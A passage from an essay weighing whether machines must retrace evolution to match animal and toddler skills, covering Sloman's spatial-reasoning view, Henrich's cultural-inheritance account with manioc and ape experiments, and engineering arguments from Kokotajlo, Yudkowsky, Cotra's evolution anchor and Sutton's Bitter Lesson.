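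Some kits are concrete and produce bodies, while others are abstract and produce ways of representing and using information. Sloman hopes the right abstract kit would let engineers build a "baby Kantian robot" that grows up to make discoveries like Euclid's.

Sloman's idea that evolution builds with kits of ready-made parts plausibly explains how it could produce complicated animals without searching every possible arrangement of molecules. The idea is much less useful as advice to engineers, because nobody has listed the parts of the kit for spatial reasoning. Programmers also build software from larger and larger ready-made parts, so having kits doesn't separate evolution from engineering. Sloman would have to show that engineers lack a particular kit.

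### Thinking without acting

Sloman agrees with Brooks that animal intelligence deserves study, but he argues in *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009) that an over-emphasis on embodiment, which Brooks's robots helped to popularise, has held up progress. He accepts that a robot that moves about must have a body. He rejects the assumptions that intelligence requires a particular kind of body and that all thinking consists of sensing and moving.

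Sloman distinguishes between using information to control immediate action and using it to reason about what is possible. An animal chasing a moving target uses what it sees at once and then overwrites it, much as Brooks's toy cars did. A person who knows a town can combine memories from many walks to plan a route to a new place long before setting out. People can also imagine a shelter that nobody has built, or see that an apple will hit a rock if it falls. Sloman thinks evolution favoured this increasingly disembodied thought because an animal facing a new danger may have no chance to learn by trial and error.

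Sloman does think bodies matter. He and Chappell point out that a hand can move independently of the eyes and a beak cannot, so animals with hands have different things to discover from animals with beaks. Models that do mathematics without bodies are still less surprising on his view than on Brooks's, but they are a problem for it, because he also thinks that people almost certainly cannot understand research mathematics without the spatial abilities they share with other species. Either the models do not understand the mathematics they produce, or there is another way to understand it.

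### Proofs, spatial tests and what would count against him

In 2017 Sloman wrote that statistical learning could not discover impossibilities or necessary truths. Mathematical proofs establish both, and machines now produce many such proofs. By early 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 84% of the International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its neural network suggests extra points and lines for the figure, and a separate program uses fixed rules to deduce what follows.

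Sloman had already responded to this sort of result. He sees no evidence that programs that prove theorems from logical axioms can model what a child, a crow or an ancient geometer does. Greek mathematicians proved theorems more than two thousand years before David Hilbert put Euclid's geometry into modern logical form in 1899. Archimedes knew how to divide any angle into three equal parts by sliding a ruler with two marks on it. Euclid's methods cannot do this, so Sloman argues that whoever discovered the technique must have reasoned about space in some other way.

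That answer works well against AlphaGeometry 2, which relies on rules that programmers gave it, but less well against general language models. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary prose, and models have since become strong at research-level mathematics. These models learned largely through gradual changes to weights, which Sloman and Chappell had thought inadequate for combining old knowledge in new ways. Sloman can still object that the models trained on a vast written record of human discoveries, which Archimedes did not have. This objection is better, but it concerns where the ideas came from and no longer supports the general claim that statistical learning cannot reach necessary truths.

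Tests of spatial reasoning support his view more. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) concludes that only top reasoning models can solve its tasks. Most models therefore failed at something people find easy, but the success of the best ones suggests that improving existing designs can fix this. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), which tests whether video models can find paths and keep track of a layout, still describes human-level spatial reasoning as challenging. However, it cites research from 2018 to 2020 for that remark, so the remark is weak evidence about current models.

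A single score can also hide differences between spatial skills. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that psychologists distinguish rotating an object in the mind from navigating or taking another person's viewpoint. It also cites studies in which spatial training improved children's mathematics, which fits Sloman's view that spatial and mathematical abilities are connected in people.

None of these tests quite measures what Sloman means, because a model may know that solid rings cannot link from having read it. In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, he proposed judging progress towards a child-like robot by a very large number of carefully designed scenarios. For a scenario based on the rings, researchers could train an ordinary neural network on handling objects, without any human text, and then have it try to link pairs of rings it had never seen. A network that relied only on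 past outcomes would have to try and fail for a while, whereas one that understood the problem would give up on closed rings at once but look for a gap in an open one, whatever the rings' colour or size.

If a machine solved many unfamiliar problems like this, that would be strong evidence against Sloman's view. He could reply that the machine only behaved as if it understood, but then he could no longer use squirrels and crows as examples, because their behaviour is also the main evidence that they understand what is possible in space.

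## The view that human competence is largely inherited through culture

Archimedes built on what earlier mathematicians had proved, including results collected by Euclid, who lived not long before him. Supporters of the cultural account think people normally depend on inherited knowledge in this way, and that an isolated human brain would achieve surprisingly little.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only forwards. Someone improves a tool or a method, others copy the new version accurately enough to keep it, and the next improvement builds on that version.

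The ratchet needs accurate copying, and small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose a recipe has five steps, each parent passes on each step correctly with probability $p$, and nobody ever restores a lost step. The chance that the whole recipe survives ten generations is

$$p^{5 \times 10} = p^{50}$$

With $p = 0.99$ this is about 61%, but with $p = 0.9$ it is about 0.5%. Real families can relearn a lost step from their neighbours, so a large, well-connected population should be able to keep more complicated skills than a small one. Laboratory experiments are consistent with this. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when participants can teach or talk to each other, and in larger or partially connected groups.

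### Detoxifying manioc

Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people often succeed by copying solutions that nobody fully understands. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes his many stories of European explorers who were stranded in unfamiliar places and usually starved, even though food was plentiful. They had ordinary human brains but lacked the local knowledge of what to eat and how to prepare it.

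His best-known case is manioc, or cassava, a staple root crop in the Amazon. Bitter varieties release cyanide. According to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, people traditionally scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then let them stand for two days before eating. Scraping removes the peel, which is especially toxic. Grating breaks open the plant's cells, so that an enzyme can reach the stored compounds and free the cyanide. Soaking washes some of it out, and heat drives off more as gas. The Tukanoans, an Amazonian people whom Henrich discusses, have a process that works without their needing to know any of this chemistry.

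Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother thought for herself about how to process cassava, in a passage quoted in *Cassavas*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying cassava, so she has a good reason to look for steps to drop. She might suppose that the aim is to remove the bitter taste, try a shorter process, and find that the bitterness still goes away and nobody falls ill after eating. This sensible experiment would mislead her, because chronic cyanide poisoning can take years or decades to show, and by then it is too late.

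Henrich gives a real example of this from Africa. Portuguese traders brought manioc there from South America in the sixteenth century, but not the methods for processing it, and chronic poisoning from it is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* objects that the process is less mysterious than Henrich suggests. Researchers found that the cyanide level fell at every stage, and the steps up to and including boiling remove most of the cyanide. Those steps also have obvious effects, so people don't need blind faith to keep doing them. Henrich's argument therefore depends on the later steps, whose benefit is much harder to notice. It also assumes that processing explains the Tukanoans' good health, although they may have evolved some tolerance of cyanide. The example still shows that a procedure can have benefits beyond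 its users' reasons for following it, but not that they have no reasons.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people depend on culture this heavily, children should become unusually good at learning from others before anything else. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other individuals. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

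The scores below are percentages of correct responses. "Theory of mind" covers two tasks, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
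| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for living in cultural groups, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills.

The results on individual tasks complicate the contrast. The tie on causality depends on a single trial in which participants had to use a stick to reach a reward, which 23% of the children and 74% of the chimpanzees managed. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Social learning was also a single task, with three trials, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social side. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still large.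 Lucky guesses also make a real difference in ability look smaller, and participants could score by luck on nine of the ten physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

Herrmann and colleagues raise another possibility, that humans are better at reasoning about causes they cannot see, which may include other people's thoughts. This would explain why the children did well on the causality tasks that involved no tool use, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward.

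Other primatologists objected to how the tests were run. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) point out that the children sat with a parent, heard instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone behind a barrier and dealt with a human. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences affected the physical tasks just as much, so of these differences only the experimenter's species could explain the pattern. Where possible, they had chosen social tasks on which earlier research had found that the experimenter's species made no substantial difference. The children were also shyer than the apes in the test room, and shyness was unrelated to the social scores.

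The reply is fairly convincing on that point, but it narrows the claim. Herrmann's team call apes skilled social learners and say that children more often copy the exact method they see, while apes often prefer their own. The chimpanzees' score of 10% may therefore partly reflect their preferences. The comparison also cannot separate evolved skills from learned ones, because the children had been using language for about a year and had lived among people who constantly showed them things.

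### Copying the useless steps

Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, and then pushed it into a lower opening to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both actions. When it was transparent and they could see that the first action achieved nothing, they tended to leave it out, but the children still copied it. According to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, many later studies have found such copying from about 14 months of age, even when the children could see that an action was irrelevant.

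Psychologists call this over-imitation. It makes the children look less intelligent than the chimpanzees, but it is a good policy for learning to prepare manioc, because a child who skipped every step she didn't understand would eventually skip one that mattered. Over-imitation is also a reason not to judge what toddlers understand only by what they do, as Sloman tends to, because a child may see that a step is useless and copy it anyway.

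Researchers disagree about why children over-imitate, copying even the useless steps in a demonstration. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* mentions the theory that they wrongly think these steps are necessary. Others think that children take the demonstration as the proper way to do things, or want to please the adult. All three explanations would have children preserve a technique, so it hardly matters for the cultural ratchet which is right. But over-imitation also preserves mistakes and superstitions, so a culture can improve only if some of its members try changes, such as leaving out a step.

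### A wheel that improved faster than people's understanding

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) directly tested Henrich's claim. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards or away from the hub.

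Two things affect the wheel's speed, as the French research agency CNRS explains in its notes on the device. One is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to get the wheel turning and grows as the weights move outwards. For a balanced wheel that starts at rest and rolls down through a height $h$ without slipping, the final speed is

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2gh}{1 + I/(mr^2)}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $I$ the moment of inertia, $m$ the mass and $r$ the radius on which the wheel rolls. A smaller $I$ gives a higher speed. The other factor is balance. If the centre of mass starts above the hub, the wheel accelerates faster because the heavy side falls as it turns. Moving the top weight outwards raises the centre of mass but also increases $I$, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

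Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person. Afterwards, each participant predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs, five testing their understanding of the moment of inertia and five the centre of mass. The wheels got faster along the chain while understanding stayed the same, as Derex and colleagues had predicted.

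In some chains, participants also wrote down a theory for the next person, but this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheel improved. Most people wrote about only one of the two factors, and those who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities and understood the other factor less well.

A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak repeated part of the experiment and concluded instead that people's own technical reasoning is essential to the improvement. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues then ran a third version with 90 participants in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Wheel speeds followed much the same course in all three cities and were close to the theoretical maximum by the fourth person. Most new participants' first attempts were slightly slower than the wheel they had inherited, which suggests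 that they were trying their own ideas. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the experiment, which records what people do, cannot reveal how they think.

Ten quiz questions may miss a vague sense of which way to move a weight, which might be enough to improve the wheel. Participants also saw a time after every attempt, so they could keep what worked without knowing why. A Tukanoan mother processing manioc gets no such measurement, and this difference matters for Henrich's argument. The wheel experiment shows that people can improve a design without much understanding when feedback is fast and accurate, but manioc processing must have improved in some other way, perhaps because families or villages with worse methods were less healthy and fewer people copied them.

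### How much individual reasoning adds

People do invent things for themselves. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which people with no experience of basket-making could plan and build a basket, and those working alone improved their designs over repeated attempts. Teaching helped but was not essential. The study attributes this to people's ability to reason about causes, but adds that working out how an object was made is much less plausible when its construction is hard to see. Basket-making may be easier to work out alone than manioc processing.

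Understanding is most valuable when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has copied a method without its reasons can use it only while the situation stays the same. If the usual material runs out, they cannot tell what would make a good substitute. The case of manioc in Africa fits this argument as well as it fits Henrich's, since farmers who knew why the roots were dangerous could have worked out a treatment without the Amazonian one.

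Henrich's position is easier to defend if it allows for partial understanding. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on a study of bow-making among Hadza hunters in East Africa, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. A hunter can know that a thicker bow is harder to draw without being able to explain the whole design, just as most engineers can't fully explain the computers they use.

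### What evolution had to supply

The cultural account still needs evolution to explain why children learn so much more from others than apes do. Henrich argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. People with better tools and food could support larger brains, which were more useful where there was more to learn.

The biologically inherited part of human competence might be simple. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a proposal that human babies attend so closely to others because their minds develop early and their movement late. A young chimpanzee can explore, but a baby who cannot yet crawl has to learn about the world largely by watching its caregivers. These habits of attention then last into later life. If this is correct, the timing of development explains much of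 what others attribute to a special inborn ability to copy. The proposal is still a hypothesis, but it shows why two species can differ greatly in what they achieve without differing as much in what they inherit biologically.

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 challenged the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent alone. Many researchers once held this view. One version of it, the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, holds that an ape can learn from others where to look or what to use, but has to work out the technique for itself.

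van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups in a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None of the 66 animals managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and over the next two months 14 others learned the technique. Each of them had watched at least nine successes at close range.

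The team compared the order in which the chimpanzees learned with who had watched whom. In their model, a chimpanzee that has seen $n$ successes learns at $1 + sn$ times the rate of one that has seen none. The team estimated $s$ to be at least 0.461, so ten observations made learning at least 5.6 times as fast. Their estimate of how many of the 14 succeeded because they had watched others is much less precise, ranging from 18.5% to 100%. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also leave open whether the animals copied the technique or only learned which objects mattered.

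In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a box with sugar water under a lid. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, before it could push a red tab to turn the lid. No bee in three colonies opened the box, although one colony had access for three hours a day over 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting sugar under the blue tab too. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging beside a demonstrator, without receiving that extra reward.

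All five successful bees had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately succeeded. A bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes nearly the same movement, so it may not need to imitate in any demanding sense.

These results show that chimpanzees and bees, like humans, can learn from others what they fail to discover alone, at least in the time allowed. Neither experiment tested for a ratchet, in which the animals would improve the technique and pass the improvement on. Learning was also slow and unreliable. Most of the chimpanzees and two-thirds of the bees never succeeded, which corresponds to a low value of $p$ in the manioc calculation. Humans may therefore differ from other animals mainly in how reliably they copy, which would be enough to make a very large difference after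 a hundred generations.

### Recorded and unrecorded skills

If the cultural account is right, machines trained on human text should gain recorded skills quickly and unrecorded ones slowly, and the unrecorded skills include mental as well as physical ones. A machine can read the steps for preparing manioc in an instant, but a daughter learns how finely to grate the root by working next to her mother, and hardly anyone writes that down. Some office work should also be difficult for machines, because it depends on employees' knowledge of how things are really done, which isn't in the manual.

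In the wheel experiment, the participants' written theories were mostly incomplete and narrowed what the next person tried. A machine that learned only from people's explanations might overlook the same possibilities. Records of what people tried and how well it worked should be more useful.

Machines can acquire some skills without records of human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. Proponents of the cultural account therefore have to accept that fast, reliable feedback can replace inherited knowledge, which brings their view closer to the engineering account. A fair test would compare how fast machines learn skills that are equally easy to check, some well documented and others passed on mainly by demonstration. If machines learned both kinds equally fast, the cultural record would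 matter less than Henrich's argument implies.

The account explains least about skills like a weaverbird's nest building and a toddler's balance. Some birds may have building traditions, but nobody thinks either skill depends on centuries of accumulated knowledge, as making a bow or a calendar does. The account can correctly predict that such skills will be hard to replicate in robots, since no written record contains them, but it can't explain how the bird or the child came to have them.

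## The view that machines need not repeat evolution

Supporters of the engineering account think engineers can choose a different design from evolution's, search for designs more cleverly than evolution did, or change the task so that a simpler machine can do it.

### Aeroplanes and birds

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a January 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses engineers' success with flight to argue that the complexity of an evolved system is almost no evidence that its function is hard to achieve. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do. A brain ten times larger would burn ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so selection favours clever circuits in a small space. A childhood ten times longer would give a child more to learn from but also more chances to die, so selection favours instincts. An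 engineer with a power station and a large store of recordings faces neither limit. The human brain would therefore look just as intricate even if a bigger and much simpler network could do the same work.

Kokotajlo thinks the invention of powered flight depended more on the ratio of an engine's power to its weight than on understanding birds. Before the first aeroplane, a sceptic could have listed many things nobody understood about birds, including how buzzards soared without flapping and how any bird kept its balance. Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, found from figures for historical engines that powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wright brothers' insight and experiments determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened.

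He calls this weak evidence because it is a single case. Much of the data on steam engines also uses the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes early engines look worse than they were. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, then tested what they had learned with wind tunnels and gliders. They kept the wing and dropped the flapping, so they still had to work out which parts of the bird to copy.

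The comparison also fails for some of the things birds do. Aeroplanes long ago overtook birds in speed, but no airliner can land on a twig. The slowest speed at which a fixed wing can hold up its load is

$$v_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2mg}{\rho\, S\, C_L}}$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $\rho$ the density of the air, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ the most lift that a wing of that shape can give. A sparrow weighs about 3 kilograms per square metre of wing and a four-seat aeroplane about 70. With equally good wings, the aeroplane would have to fly nearly five times as fast to stay up. The sparrow gets rid of its remaining speed by tipping back and beating its wings, then closes its toes around the twig. Aircraft designers gave up on all this, and airports laid runways instead. When engineers at Stanford did want a drone that could catch a branch, in 2021, they gave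 it legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's.

The aeroplane argument works best where people are free to change the task. A dishwasher can clean plates without hands because a person loads it. Soft packaging and suction grippers have similarly developed together, as Brooks describes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), and suction is now the easiest way for a robot to pick up a soft parcel. But engineers have much less freedom to change the task when a machine must weave grass while clinging to a twig, or cope with whatever cups and door handles it finds in a stranger's kitchen.

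Kokotajlo says that a sceptic who names something brains do that machines can't must also argue that machines need it for the job and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. He thinks sample efficiency, meaning how little practice a learner needs, may be a good candidate. If a machine learned to run a company more slowly than a person does, the world might have changed before it was any good, and it would have made expensive mistakes in the meantime. He still isn't convinced, because in 1895 someone could have said similar things about the energy efficiency of birds, which aeroplanes turned out not to need, and about flight control, which turned out to be easier than it looked. For a robot that has to learn in people's homes, the argument from sample efficiency seems stronger than he allows, because the robot can't break huge numbers of plates while it learns.

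### A slow and limited designer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, makes a related argument about the designer. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses standard results from population genetics to show how slowly natural selection works. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers 3% more children, a large advantage by the standards of mutations, so $s = 0.03$. In a population of $N$, the mutation takes on average

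$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations to reach everyone, if it spreads at all. For a population of 100,000 this is 768 generations. The chance that a new copy spreads instead of dying out by bad luck is only about $2s$, or 6%.

In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular mutation appears about once every hundred generations. Each new copy has a 6% chance of eventually spreading through the population, so the average wait for one that succeeds is nearly 1,700 generations. Spreading then takes another 920 generations. At 25 years per human generation, changing a single letter would take about 65,000 years.

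Many such changes can spread through a sexual species at the same time, so evolution as a whole is faster than this suggests. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with parts that depend on one another. If mutation B helps only animals that already have A, selection can hardly favour B until A is common. A human programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can make one part in anticipation of another. She can also find the part of a design that is failing and change only that part. Other programmers can copy her work the same day, whereas snakes cannot pass their venom on to foxes.

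Training neural networks has some of the same advantages, although nobody designs the weights by hand. A mutation is a change in a random direction, whereas the training rule described earlier calculates which way to move each weight, for all the weights at once. In a network with a billion weights, a random nudge typically changes performance by only about 1/40,000 as much as a calculated nudge of the same small size, and half the time the change is for the worse.

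These advantages are much weaker when nobody can say exactly what to improve. The programmer can make progress in an afternoon because she knows what each part is for. The training rule needs a measure of error that it can calculate and reduce step by step, and no such formula exists for whether a nest will survive a storm. Evolution didn't need one because every animal lived or died in the real world. Yudkowsky grants that biology is still ahead in some areas, and that people can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. His calculations are good evidence that the time evolution took is a poor measure of how long engineers will take, but they don't show that engineers can find any particular design.

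### The cost of running evolution again

Someone with no ideas about how intelligence works could in principle produce it by rerunning evolution on a computer. Several researchers have estimated how much computation this would take, to set a rough upper limit on how hard the problem can be.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, start with the neurons that a computer would have to simulate. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, $10^5$, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons, and they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes anything from about one operation, in models that treat groups of neurons as a unit, to $10^{10}$ in models that include the neuron's branches. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run $10^9$ times faster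 than life:

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times (10^{0}\ \text{to}\ 10^{10}) = 10^{34}\ \text{to}\ 10^{44}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Shulman and Bostrom give the lower end as $10^{31}$, a thousand times less than their own inputs imply, but the conclusion is the same. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached $10^{16}$. Computers had recently been improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would improve them by a factor of only about $10^{15}$.

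Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report that forecast when AI might transform the world. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, she treated the brain as a proof of concept and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. One of her answers was the computation a single brain performs while growing up, which is roughly $10^{24}$ operations at a rate of $10^{15}$ a second. Another was the evolution anchor, the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons.

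Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical animal over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. With $10^{21}$ worms alive at once, each performing $10^4$ operations a second, the total is

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

The worms dominate because there are so many of them. By the same reckoning, today's roughly seven billion human brains perform slightly less computation than the worms do. Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is a number of operations per second. Running the low end of their simulation for a year would take about $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations, which nearly matches Cotra's estimate.

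An H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second and draws 700 watts. Doing $10^{41}$ operations on such chips would use as much energy as humanity now consumes in about a hundred million years. Nobody proposes to do this, but the estimate is useful as a ceiling because most of the evolutionary process was wasteful as a way of producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that selection also acted on defences against parasites, that mutations which had always been lethal kept recurring, and that selection often favoured brains that used less energy over better ones. Engineers could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether doing so would reduce the computation by a factor of $10^5$, $10^{10}$ or $10^{25}$. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

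Even the upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution may be too low. Sempere (2022) argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the estimate counts the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player, and simulated animals would likewise need weather, food and enemies. He doesn't know how detailed that environment would have to be. The computer game Minecraft runs on a machine capable of about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations a second, while simulating a physically realistic Earth could be far beyond any supercomputer.

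Doubling Cotra's budget of $10^{25}$ operations a second to include a simulated environment would provide one computer able to run Minecraft for every patch of the Earth's surface five metres square. That might be enough to evolve something that reasons about abstract problems, and Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world designed to reward such reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. But it would not be enough to evolve a weaver bird, because the grass strips it weaves bend, slip and spring back in ways that Minecraft's blocks do not. Leaving the environment out of the budget therefore matters most for the physical skills that machines still lack.

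Later reviews of Cotra's forecast have concentrated on parts other than the evolution anchor. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compares the forecast with newer ones and judges that her date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. Her figures implied that the effective computing power behind AI, which counts both more chips and better methods, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to figures he takes from a 2025 review, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. The main error was in the methods, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency tripled each year instead. Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if he drops the evolution anchor and all the others except the one based on a human brain handling tasks of hours to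 days.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a more critical reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can check that number directly until someone builds such a system. The faster progress in methods still supports the engineering account, because it shows that people can improve how machines learn within years. But that progress comes mostly from work on models of language and images, so it is a weak guide to how quickly robots' hands will improve.

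### What our own existence can tell us

All these estimates assume that evolution on Earth was a fair sample. Perhaps almost every planet with life fails to produce intelligence, and Earth was extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life with one in which it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$. If the second universe is big enough to contain anyone, the people in it will also find that intelligence evolved on their planet.

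This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain places contain anybody to make the observation. Let $E$ be the observation that intelligence evolved on one's own planet. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, gives

$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid E)}{P(\text{hard} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{easy})}{P(E \mid \text{hard})} \times \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}$$

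Every observer sees $E$, so both probabilities in the middle fraction are 1 and the odds do not change. Our existence alone is then no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If it was hard, rerunning Earth's history once would probably not produce it, and the true upper bound would be Cotra's figure multiplied by the number of planets that would have to be simulated.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from our own existence to how easily intelligence evolves. On the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption very strongly supports the view that it does. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find it suspicious to settle a question about evolution with almost no biological evidence. On the self-sampling assumption, a person should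 reason as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and the answer then has to rest on the biological record.

The observation selection effect hides how hard something was to evolve only if observers could not exist without it. People would exist whether or not weaverbirds had evolved, so the existence of weaverbirds is ordinary evidence that natural selection can produce animals that weave nests. The same applies to clever animals outside our own line of descent.

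Crows are the most useful case, along with the octopuses that Moravec discussed. Some crows make tools, even though their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and their forebrains are laid out quite differently from ours. Carl Shulman concludes in a set of slides that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants was relatively easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor. Human intelligence may then have been easy to evolve too, or there may be a very improbable step between a crow's level and ours. The common ancestor may also, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case these animals don't count as independent successes.

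This uncertainty matters less for matching the abilities of the bird and the toddler than for building human-level AI, because perception, movement and some problem-solving evolved in several lineages. These abilities may still be hard to engineer, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years in each lineage, and all the lineages may have started with useful neurons that engineers don't fully understand.

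### Hard steps or a long wait

The timing of evolution offers another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans appeared late in the period when Earth can support complex life because their evolution required several very unlikely steps. If there are $n$ such steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the planet has, the chance of having completed them all by time $t$ grows as $t^n$. On the rare planets that succeed within the habitable period $T$, the average time left over is

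$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

If Earth is habitable for about five billion years in total and has one billion left, this suggests roughly four hard steps. Candidates include the origin of life and the first complex cells.

A team led by the geobiologist Daniel Mills questioned this model in *Science Advances* in 2025. They proposed that the steps may not have been improbable, and that each major step may have happened fairly soon after conditions allowed. Animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of Earth's history the air and sea held too little of it. A step that seems to have occurred only once may have occurred several times in lines that later died out, or the first line to take it may have crowded out later ones.

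If this proposal is right, much of the time before the first fish was spent waiting for the planet to change. That would weaken Brooks's 1990 inference that evolution spent so long on the basics because they were hard, since engineers don't have to wait for oxygen. The proposal is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by looking for signs of repeated origins in the fossil and genetic record. It also concerns events such as the rise of complex cells, so it doesn't show how hard it is to control a hand.

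### What engineers left to learning and what they built in

The history of AI provides more direct evidence about what a machine needs to start with. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that methods that use ever cheaper computing eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a program beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, statistical programs for recognising speech beat those that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Early vision researchers programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but later networks learned from examples what to look for.

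Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complicated because the world is. He concludes that engineers should stop building in their own ideas about space or objects and supply only general methods that can discover such things. This is good advice against hand-coding a theory of how toddlers think, but it doesn't show that a learner can start with nothing, because what evolution gave animals may be quite unlike the theories engineers tried to program. Sutton's examples also come from games, where a computer can score millions of attempts, and from speech and images, where recordings are plentiful, rather than from tasks in which a body has to touch things.
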